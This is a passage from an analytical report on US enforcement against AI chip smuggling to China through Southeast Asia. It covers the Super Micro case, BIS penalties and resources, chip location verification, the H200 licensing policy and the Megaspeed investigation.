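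Prosecutors allege that in 2024 and 2025 Liaw and Chang steered orders for about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm that was ostensibly building AI infrastructure in Thailand. *Контрабанда на миллиарды*, a summary of the indictment by the Azerbaijani news site haqqin.az, adds that the buyer signed papers falsely naming itself as the final user, and that a separate logistics firm repackaged the servers for shipment to China.

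The $2.5 billion is the value of the orders placed through the Southeast Asian buyer. According to the indictment, at least $510 million of servers, about a fifth of that total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Those servers contained Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips. From 15 May 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for large sales to Thailand. The sellers may have rushed the shipments to beat that deadline, but this is conjecture based on the timing.

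The alleged scheme defeated both supplier checks and inspections. According to the indictment, the defendants pressed Super Micro's compliance staff to speed up shipments and misled the company's auditors and Commerce Department inspectors by staging non-working replicas with genuine serial-number labels while the real servers were on their way to China. Avellar and Grunewald say that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Super Micro's staff would have had to overrule one of the company's founders, whereas the compliance controls that stopped the Zheng group had to screen out strangers.

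They would also have had to question a very large customer. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the alleged front company supplied one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025.

Some US officials think Nvidia should have noticed too. In their view, OBON plainly lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity its purchases required, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres operating. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If an eight-chip server costs $450,000 and draws 14 kilowatts, $2.5 billion buys about 5,600 servers, which need about 78 megawatts before cooling. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag, and that start-ups can use servers as collateral to raise money for data-centre space. That may be true of some buyers, but a supplier could still ask where a buyer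 will keep the servers until it has that space.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, under a deal with prosecutors. The court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board. Chang has not appeared in court. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

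Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, which said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. The company pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through the United Arab Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*. In August 2026 Taiwan separately indicted nine people for allegedly forging documents to hide illegal server exports to China. They reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to an Ars Technica report reposted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

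### How long the cases take

The table lists the main criminal cases over AI chips. The entries give the government's account, except for what Sun has admitted.

| Case | Dated conduct | Charges or arrest | Value | Route | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Kelly and English | May 2023 onwards; first large order October 2023 | March 2026 | $170 million order, never filled | False buyers in Thailand | Zheng in custody (May 2026) |
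| Ho, Li and two others, Florida | October 2024 to January 2025 | November 2025 | $4 million in wire transfers from China | Tampa front company, then Malaysia and Thailand | Government seeking forfeiture of 50 H200 chips (May 2026) |
| Hsu, Gong and Yuan, Texas | October 2024 to May 2025 | December 2025 | $160 million | Bought in the US; Malaysia and Thailand among declared destinations | Gong and Yuan in custody (December 2025) |
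| Liaw, Chang and Sun (Super Micro) | 2024 to 2025 | March 2026 | $2.5 billion in orders; at least $510 million specifically alleged to have reached China | Thailand | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges; Chang has not appeared |
| Lui, California | – | October 2026 | $300 million | – | Arrested and charged |

Charges came seven months after the last dated conduct in the Texas case and ten months after it in the Florida and Super Micro cases. In the Zheng case, 29 months passed between the $170 million order and the arrests, even though the order had failed. These intervals probably make enforcement look quicker than it is, because they leave out diversions that investigators are still working on or have never found. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, said most investigations take years to develop.

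The punishment also only begins with charges. Sun pleaded guilty, but his sentencing will still come about 28 months after the May 2025 shipments. At the 10 per cent discount rate used earlier, a $25 million loss that far off is worth about $20 million on the day of the offence, which raises the break-even chance of punishment from 20 to 25 per cent. The delay may do more harm through its effect on other brokers. For ten months, anyone in the trade who had heard about the servers would have seen half a billion dollars' worth reach China with no public consequence.

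A slow investigation can also run past the five-year limit for bringing a case. Peters, BIS's enforcement chief, has asked Congress to double the limit to ten years, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. A longer limit would save some old cases, but it would not speed up new ones and might reduce the pressure on investigators to finish.

### Who pays, and how much

Large American companies have paid by far the biggest sums. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a subsidiary in South Korea. This was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. Cadence, the chip-design software company, had accepted its $95 million penalty seven months earlier. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress of a $36 million settlement in a case involving Bosch (Kessler (2026),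 in *FY27 BIS Budget*).

Two cases account for most of BIS's recent civil penalties. Cadence's penalty was 88 per cent of the $108 million BIS imposed in the 2025 fiscal year. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts civil penalties in the first six and a half months of the 2026 fiscal year at just over $258 million, of which Applied Materials accounted for about 98 per cent. Neither case involved AI servers sold through a Southeast Asian reseller. A broker in Johor could reasonably conclude from them that BIS can collect very large fines from American manufacturers, but would learn almost nothing about its own risk.

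Individuals can face prison. The Super Micro defendants face up to 20 years, but sentences in export cases are often much shorter. In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS investigations led to 65 convictions of people and companies and a total of 2,668 months of imprisonment, an average of about 41 months per conviction. That average is a poor guide to chip smuggling because it includes drug and firearms cases, one of which ended in a 16-year sentence. In cases closer to chip diversion, one defendant received 33 months over a machine tool sent to Russia, and another received 30 months over aircraft parts for a sanctioned buyer in Venezuela. A third received five years' probation and 25 hours of community service over toxins and chemicals sent to China.

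Foreign intermediaries seem the hardest to punish. The major cases that Kessler described to Congress include no fine on a Southeast Asian reseller. BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies, but collecting them is harder. Commerce can instead cut off their supplies by adding them to the Entity List. It did this to seven Southeast Asian companies on 23 November 2026, including the Singapore data-centre firm Megaspeed, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Like a denial order, a listing threatens an established business far more than a shell company.

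Penalties are therefore very uneven, although this may reflect the limited reach of American courts more than deliberate leniency. The agency's finances could add to the imbalance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents bring in between three and ten times their cost in fines each year. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, made a similar case, comparing his unit's $87 million cost in the 2025 fiscal year with $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures. An agency that has to justify its budget this way has a reason to pursue a solvent American manufacturer rather than a broker with no money, even when the broker is diverting more chips.

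### How much BIS can investigate

The agency's resources have grown quickly from a low base.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole BIS budget | about $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement unit positions | – | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 11 | 25 | 65 |

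The figures in the last row may not be comparable. The figure of 11, from the amendment filed with the House Rules Committee, is the number of export control officers in 2025, while Kessler's 25 is the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas. Kessler did not say how many of the 25 work in Southeast Asia. The figure of one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, which still circulates, predates the recent expansion. The 2026 budget provided for new officers in Taiwan and Finland.

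Export control officers carried out about 88 per cent of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 1,620. If 11 officers did all of these, each averaged about 147, or nearly three a week, often across several countries. At that pace, an officer could count boxes and read labels but would struggle to test whether thousands of servers worked.

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The 2027 request includes about 290 new special agents, 57 analysts and 38 engineers, some of whom would serve as expert witnesses in prosecutions.

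Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December 2026, two months into the fiscal year. The House Appropriations Committee backed the full $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of 12 November, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would provide about $414 million. Either would be a large increase on the $235 million for 2026. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, the White House was asking for exemptions in the next stopgap bill, which suggests that full-year funding was still some way off. Stopgap bills generally hold agencies near their previous level, so BIS probably cannot yet hire most of the agents it wants.

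### Checking where chips are

Tracking the chips could reduce the need for visits. CSET's researchers favour ping-based location verification, which times a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies, using a secret key to prove its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives t milliseconds after the message left, the chip can be at most about 100t km away.

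Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A chip in Johor that answers in 2 milliseconds must be within 200 km. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is where it should be. A slow reply is harder to interpret because a congested network could also cause it. A chip that is switched off or in a warehouse does not reply, so Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method reveals little about chips before they are installed. The method also cannot show who is renting a chip's computing power.

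In CSET's 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed whether five groups of methods were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips were not secure enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. The researchers still recommend physical inspections as a supplement, especially after a ping has raised suspicion, and Feldgoise acknowledged that ping-based checks have serious limitations.

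Avellar and Grunewald also rate both of these methods highly effective, but they are more favourable than CSET's team to some of the others. They give video inspections a medium rating and random return requests, in which an operator must send back a particular chip at short notice, a high one. CSET's team judged mail-in inspections insufficiently secure. Anyone holding a warehouse of replicas would have struggled to meet a return request, but neither verdict rests on a field trial against real smugglers.

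In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called proposed chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill that contains them, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. But on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This requirement weakens the association's claim that tracking may be infeasible.

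Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, would direct Commerce to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December 2026 it was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had agreed on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for decades.

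Much would depend on which mechanism Commerce chose. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and allowed several methods, including "periodic" on-site audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them. Commerce could fix this in its rules by requiring short notice and unpredictable dates.

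### Auditors and informers

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could accredit independent auditors to inspect data centres, guide video walkthroughs and review how exporters vet their customers. No such system exists yet. Accredited auditors would let inspections keep pace with the chip trade without BIS having to hire staff at the same rate, and those already based in Malaysia or Thailand could visit more often than a travelling American official. But an auditor chosen and paid by the exporter or operator would have a reason to overlook problems. BIS could reduce that risk by assigning auditors itself and rechecking some of their work. The Super Micro allegations also suggest that auditors would need to test whether the machines run, not just check their labels.

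Insiders may be better able than any auditor to expose a staged inspection. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would pay informers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected in cases their information made possible. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informer every 30 days.

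In the earlier example, a $20 million fine would bring the informer $2 million to $6 million. If a broker expected to make $5 million from the diversion, one of its employees might well earn more by reporting it than by keeping quiet. Everyone who knows about a scheme then becomes a risk to its owner, and producing false paperwork, repackaging and staging servers involves quite a few people.

However, the reward depends on how much of the fine the government collects. If it could collect only $5 million from a shell company, the informer's 10 to 30 percent would be $500,000 to $1.5 million, while the same share of the Applied Materials penalty would be $25 million to $76 million. The bill would therefore most encourage tips about rich American companies, which BIS can already punish. It would also bar employers from retaliating, but that might do little to protect a warehouse worker in Johor.

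Location checks, auditors and rewards would all give BIS more leads, but it already has more than it can handle. If BIS found twice as many diversions but its agents could still complete only 20 cases a year, the authorities would punish no more diverters than before. Suppliers could still deter some diversion if Nvidia and the server makers cut off any customer whose chips stopped responding to location checks. Otherwise, BIS would need more investigators to pursue the new leads.

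## Waived rules, licences to China and stalled cases

More investigators would make little difference where senior officials have suspended a rule, licensed a sale or withheld a penalty. The Trump administration did each of these at least once between May 2025 and November 2026. Some of these decisions were ordinary changes of policy, while others left a rule or penalty in place but unused. Some mattered much more than others to distributors in Southeast Asia.

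### Two rules on hold

Commerce's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule is the clearest case of waived enforcement. It was probably the most important decision of the period for a reseller in Johor, because buyers without a Chinese parent company could still receive large shipments without a licence check.

BIS suspended a second rule more formally. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they owned at least half. Their stakes count together. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* gives the example of a firm covered because two listed companies own 30 and 20 per cent of it. Supporters wanted to stop blacklisted Chinese firms from buying restricted goods through new subsidiaries. According to Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms*, Beijing called the rule "extremely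 egregious" and retaliated with sweeping controls on rare-earth minerals. The two governments then agreed to suspend their measures for a year. The Affiliates Rule's suspension began on 10 November 2025, about six weeks after the rule took effect.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. That day, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, when the wider trade truce also ends. The agency gave no substantive reason, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS has neither repealed nor revised the rule, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes, so it will take effect again in January unless the agency acts again.

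This was a lawful change of policy, not a waiver, but exporters could not tell what would happen after the suspension ended. Squire Patton Boggs read the wording of the first suspension as a sign that the rule might remain a bargaining tool, and the two-month extension supports that reading.

Suspending the Affiliates Rule probably had little direct effect on AI chips. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company already needed a licence for advanced chips under the 2023 rule, whether or not its parent was on the Entity List. The Affiliates Rule would have extended the requirement to some companies with no Chinese parent but several shareholders on the Entity List, and it mattered more for goods that the 2023 rule did not cover. The suspension may also have affected how carefully companies check their customers. Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) urged companies that had "paused or deprioritized"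 their preparations to resume them quickly, which suggests that some clients had put theirs off.

### The H20 and H200 licences

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with performance low enough to satisfy earlier US rules. In April 2025 the company disclosed that the US government had blocked sales of the chip to China, and it took a $5.5 billion charge on unsold stock. In July it said sales would resume. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from China in exchange for licences. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) describes similar reversals over chip-design software and aircraft parts. Washington had restricted both by late May and soon lifted the restrictions in trade talks.

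These were changes in licensing policy, and sellers still needed a licence after July. They were unusual for their speed and the reason given for them. Lutnick played down the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip but also said the resumption was part of negotiations over rare earths and magnets. Five Democratic senators called it "an abrupt departure" from the administration's view in April that such chips posed a serious security risk, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration’s AI Chip Sales to China*.

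In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, for a 25 per cent fee. The chips were to pass through the United States for security screening. Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify After Trump Moves To Allow H200* explains that this route let the government collect the fee as an import tariff, since the law bars taxes on exports. In January 2026 BIS wrote the new policy into its regulations by adopting case-by-case review.

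On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to make the licence applications public. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) puts requests at 3.4 million chips. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or about 26 per cent. Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, and most of the rest were AMD's. Four companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD) accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 per cent.

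Far fewer chips reached China than were approved. According to Outlook India, Reuters found no deliveries by May, although about ten companies had clearance to buy, and Kessler told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that the large approved orders for Alibaba, Tencent and others are marked "not shipped" in the released documents. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The 879,868 approvals therefore show how far policy had loosened, but give almost no indication of how many chips Chinese companies could use.

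The new policy was lawful, but BIS may not have applied it carefully. The committee said that some Nvidia applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling. Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms* recounts that New York Times reporters visited the offices of two companies named in the applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, and found them empty. Mast called them "fake companies". Commerce replied that each allocation came with a finding that the transfer posed little risk of diversion. If BIS did license companies that exist only on paper, the fault would lie in its vetting, not in the decision to allow sales.

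### The reported freeze

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former officials, reported that BIS had instructions to avoid tough moves on China so as not to disrupt trade talks or a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. According to The Star's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says*, Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the White House and Commerce did not reply to requests for comment.

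If there was such an instruction, it did not last long, because two months later BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, about as tough a move as Beijing could have expected. The evidence of restraint is better for the period after the truce of autumn 2025. Commerce added no company from any country to the Entity List between October 2025 and 23 November 2026. In June 2026 Reuters reported that, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, the administration had held back the listing of the AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others that officials had flagged as security risks. Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) cites a February Reuters report that the administration had shelved several further technology restrictions before a summit.

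Shelving a restriction that never took effect is a choice about how strict to be. The pause in Entity List additions is closer to waived enforcement, because the list stayed in the regulations and officials had named candidates for it, but Commerce did not act. The pause was not announced, unlike the waiver of the AI Diffusion Rule, so distributors could learn of it only from leaks or by noticing month after month that no new names appeared. Because Commerce listed nobody, the pause did not favour one suspected company over another.

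### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment into Malaysia and developed data centres across Southeast Asia. Its customers reportedly included Alibaba. Renting computing power to a Chinese company was not in itself illegal, but US authorities suspected that some of the chips had gone on to China.

Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) describes a joint statement about the case that the Commerce and Justice departments issued on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then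 took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments promised to apply "the full extent of the law" to any crime that may have occurred, but they did not mention the Entity List.

According to the New York Times, cited in NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce investigators in August 2025 to ask about the Megaspeed case. He wrote that Kessler, the head of BIS, had authorised him to contact them. The investigators declined to meet him, and some officials worried that contact with Nvidia could compromise their work. Kessler told the team to follow the rules. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to suspend its inquiry and hand over the case.

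Citing Bloomberg, Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* reports that in the weeks after Teter approached Kessler, BIS staff on the case had to send any request involving Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first. They also reportedly could not mention Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in outside communications. People familiar with the matter said no other company had such arrangements. Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department made its request in late 2025 and that BIS had made no progress since, despite having enough evidence to proceed.

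None of this proves that Nvidia obtained favourable treatment. NDTV Profit reports no evidence that Kessler ordered investigators to share information or change their findings, or that Teter's email caused the transfer. Prosecutors often have good reasons to ask a civil agency to stand back, since parallel interviews and document requests can damage a criminal case. If Bloomberg is right, the special rules for Nvidia are the strongest sign of unequal treatment, because they made a single supplier harder to investigate.

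Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia's no-sell decision. The orders may have predated the decision, or server makers may have filled them without Nvidia's agreement. Bloomberg also found from trade records that Nvidia's inventory checks had missed 50,000 chips that Megaspeed bought through hardware partners. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses containing the missing hardware but would not say how many chips it found there. A supplier can in principle punish a distributor without the government's help by refusing to sell to it, but the penalty is weak if server makers can keep supplying the distributor.

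Commerce could have stopped these shipments by listing Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November 2026 that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had favoured listing it for months but that Commerce had not, according to Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China’s access to advanced*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused Lutnick of having "delayed action on repeated national security warnings". She also cited reports that the government had imposed no interim export restrictions when the case moved to the Justice Department, according to Yeni Safak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*.

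The criminal investigation does not fully explain the wait. A listing requires no trial. Prosecutors might have wanted to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed's chief executive had known of the inquiry since the interview in June 2025. By October 2025, the New York Times had reported it and Senator Tom Cotton had written to Lutnick to request an investigation. Prosecutors may have had other, undisclosed reasons, such as protecting a source or keeping the company's cooperation. The general pause in listings could also explain the wait, even if nobody intervened on Megaspeed's behalf.

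Commerce added Megaspeed and six companies linked to it to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection and ten days after Bessent's complaint. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Speedmatrix in 2024, with Speedmatrix's entire business as collateral. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis*. Even if the Affiliates Rule had been in force, it would not have caught this kind of tie, because it depends on ownership.

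By then the listing changed less than it would have earlier, because the new export rule had introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand four days before. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's chip purchases, because Commerce left out a designation that extends it to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips made in Taiwan and the listing means that BIS will apply a presumption of denial to any licence application. In June 2025, a listing would have imposed a licence requirement on a company that could in practice buy the chips without a licence, assuming it had no Chinese parent.

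The government has announced no charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive. Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations. It also says Singapore closed its investigation earlier in 2026 without acting against the company. But the day after the listing, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country's investigation would continue. Whether or not Megaspeed diverted anything, other distributors could see that a company under investigation since 2024 was still importing hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips late in 2025.

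### The case that reversals weaken deterrence

Critics argue that these decisions opened export controls to bargaining. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Gordon that the H20 deal suggested the government now chose what to ban on "political whim", which she called ruinous for a working system of export controls. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, said the deal signalled that security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". Cantwell argued that the 25 per cent charge on H200s gives the government a financial incentive to approve exports.

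Krishnamoorthi was talking about the message to China and American allies. His argument applies to a broker in Singapore only if the broker notices the reversals, concludes from them that the government might also drop a control or case affecting the broker's own trade, and expects this to happen before any punishment arrives. The broker might think of ZTE, the Chinese telecoms company that escaped a ban on American supplies in 2018 after Trump intervened.

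In the earlier example, with a 25 per cent chance of detection and a break-even point of 20 per cent, diversion becomes profitable if the broker believes that more than one in five detected cases will lapse because policy has changed. Slow cases make this easier to believe. If a broker thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a political deal will end its case, the case has a 78 per cent chance (0.9 raised to the power 2.33) of surviving 28 months, which is how long Sun will have waited for his sentence. The broker's chance of punishment then falls from 25 to 19.6 per cent, just below the break-even point.

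So far, though, there is no sign that a policy change has ended an AI chip prosecution. The Florida defendants allegedly smuggled H200s, and prosecutors were still seeking forfeiture of 50 of them in May 2026, five months after Trump had allowed sales of that chip. The Super Micro indictment also covered H200s. Cadence accepted its $95 million penalty for illegal exports of chip-design technology in the same summer that Washington relaxed its new controls on chip-design software. These cases give brokers little reason to expect that a later licence will excuse an earlier diversion.

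The argument is stronger for administrative penalties. The government reportedly kept more than 100 companies off the Entity List to preserve the truce, and it listed Megaspeed 17 months after inspecting it. Such a delay can help a company greatly even if the government eventually punishes it. The pause therefore removed the tool best suited to acting against foreign resellers, although prosecutors continued to bring cases.

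### The case that licensed sales reduce smuggling

The opposing argument is that licences weaken the incentive to smuggle, because a Chinese company that can lawfully buy an H200 has no reason to pay a smuggler much more than the licensed price. If brokers charge a premium of 50 per cent, the break-even chance of punishment is 20 per cent by the formula used earlier, m/(m + 2). If the same chip becomes available under licence and Nvidia passes on the whole 25 per cent fee, the smuggler's premium can hardly exceed 25 per cent, and the break-even chance falls to 0.25/2.25, or about 11 per cent. Without licences, Congress would have to double the maximum fine to lower the break-even chance that far.

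US officials have mostly defended the sales on grounds other than reducing smuggling. Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and Bessent said he did not want Huawei's chips to become the standard in emerging markets. Neither aim requires smuggling to fall, so the substitution argument rests more on economic reasoning than on the administration's aims.

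It also depends on several conditions that the H200 policy did not meet. The licensed chips have to arrive, and very few did. The licences have to cover a large share of demand, but by May 2026 BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips requested. Some companies may have asked for more than they needed, and Beijing was considering its own limits on H200 purchases, so the true shortfall was probably smaller than 2.5 million chips. The licensed chip also has to be a good substitute for the smuggled one, but Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips remained off limits, and the Super Micro servers allegedly contained B200s as well as H200s. Licensing also does not supply buyers whom BIS would refuse, including the military users that the controls chiefly aim to stop.

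Defenders of the administration can also say that governments are entitled to change their policies. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that H200 sales conflict with the Export Control Reform Act's aim of restricting exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. They quoted the Justice Department's own description of the chips as "integral to modern military applications", according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. This objection is serious, but even an unwise policy does not necessarily encourage anyone to break the rules that remain.

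Prosecutions continued throughout. The joint statement on Megaspeed cited 17 defendants in six investigations, accused of smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. The Justice Department announced charges in the Texas case on the day that Trump disclosed his H200 decision. It unsealed the Super Micro indictment on 19 March 2026 (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a month after reports that the White House had shelved other restrictions on China. A broker with staff, assets or travel plans in the United States had good reason to take these cases seriously. The statement also claimed an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration, but this is weaker evidence of deterrence because fines on Applied Materials and Cadence account for most of the recent total.

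### What each argument predicts

Both arguments can be tested, at least in principle, because they predict different behaviour.

| What to observe | If reversals weaken deterrence | If licensed sales replace smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| Premium for smuggled H200s | Falls, because more distributors offer them | Falls, because buyers have a lawful source |
| Number of H200s smuggled | Rises | Falls |
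| Diversion of chips still banned, such as the B200 | Rises too | Changes little |
| Timing | Soon after a waiver or reversal becomes known | Mostly when licensed chips arrive in quantity |
| Distributors' conduct | More accept suspicious orders and spend less on vetting | Some leave smuggling for licensed trade |

Both arguments predict that the price of smuggled chips will fall, so deciding between them also requires an estimate of how many chips are smuggled. The timing is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because a Chinese buyer that expects a licensed chip within a few months may stop buying from smugglers as soon as the policy is announced. But with so few deliveries, the H200 licences can have replaced only a small amount of smuggling by late 2026. The H20 ban of April to July 2025 allows a somewhat cleaner comparison, because it took away a chip that Chinese companies had been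 buying legally.

The two effects could also occur together, with smuggling of H200s falling while diversion of B200s rises. A count of all smuggled chips would then hide both changes.

Substitution may apply even to the waiver of the AI Diffusion Rule, which licensed no sales to China. The waiver let data centres in Malaysia keep buying chips on a large scale, and Chinese companies could then rent computing power there instead of smuggling servers into China. The long delay in listing Megaspeed also left computing power for Chinese customers to rent, but it is harder to defend on these grounds because it let a company keep buying chips when the government already suspected it of diverting them.

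## How distributors and data-centre operators respond to enforcement gaps

Companies that buy, resell or host chips will react differently to a waiver or a stalled case, depending on how much they want to know about their customers. Some try to comply, some avoid questions whose answers might lose them a sale, and others knowingly divert chips. The table shows what each group can see of enforcement and how it would probably react, based on the break-even calculation.

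| Intermediary | What it can see | Likely response to steady enforcement | Likely response to a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to comply | Published rules, fines on large companies, suppliers' conditions | Screens customers more strictly and may refuse lawful ones | Puts off spending on checks, or stays cautious because the rules are unclear |
| Avoids asking | The same, and whether sellers that fail to ask get into trouble | Starts asking, or drops its riskiest customers | Accepts the buyer's paperwork |
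| Diverts knowingly | Blocked orders, seizures, arrests and talk in the trade | Changes its route or company name, or leaves the business | Expands, while new firms enter |

People within one company can respond differently to enforcement gaps. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say a co-founder was arranging the diversion while the company's compliance staff were supposed to be preventing it.

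### Companies that try to comply

Distributors and data-centre operators learn about enforcement mainly from official guidance and their lawyers. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises suppliers to confirm that a customer has enough power, cooling and floor space for the servers it orders, and to write audit and termination rights into contracts. Banks should look for payments from companies not named in the shipping documents, and question new companies that start making large cross-border payments soon after a rule changes.

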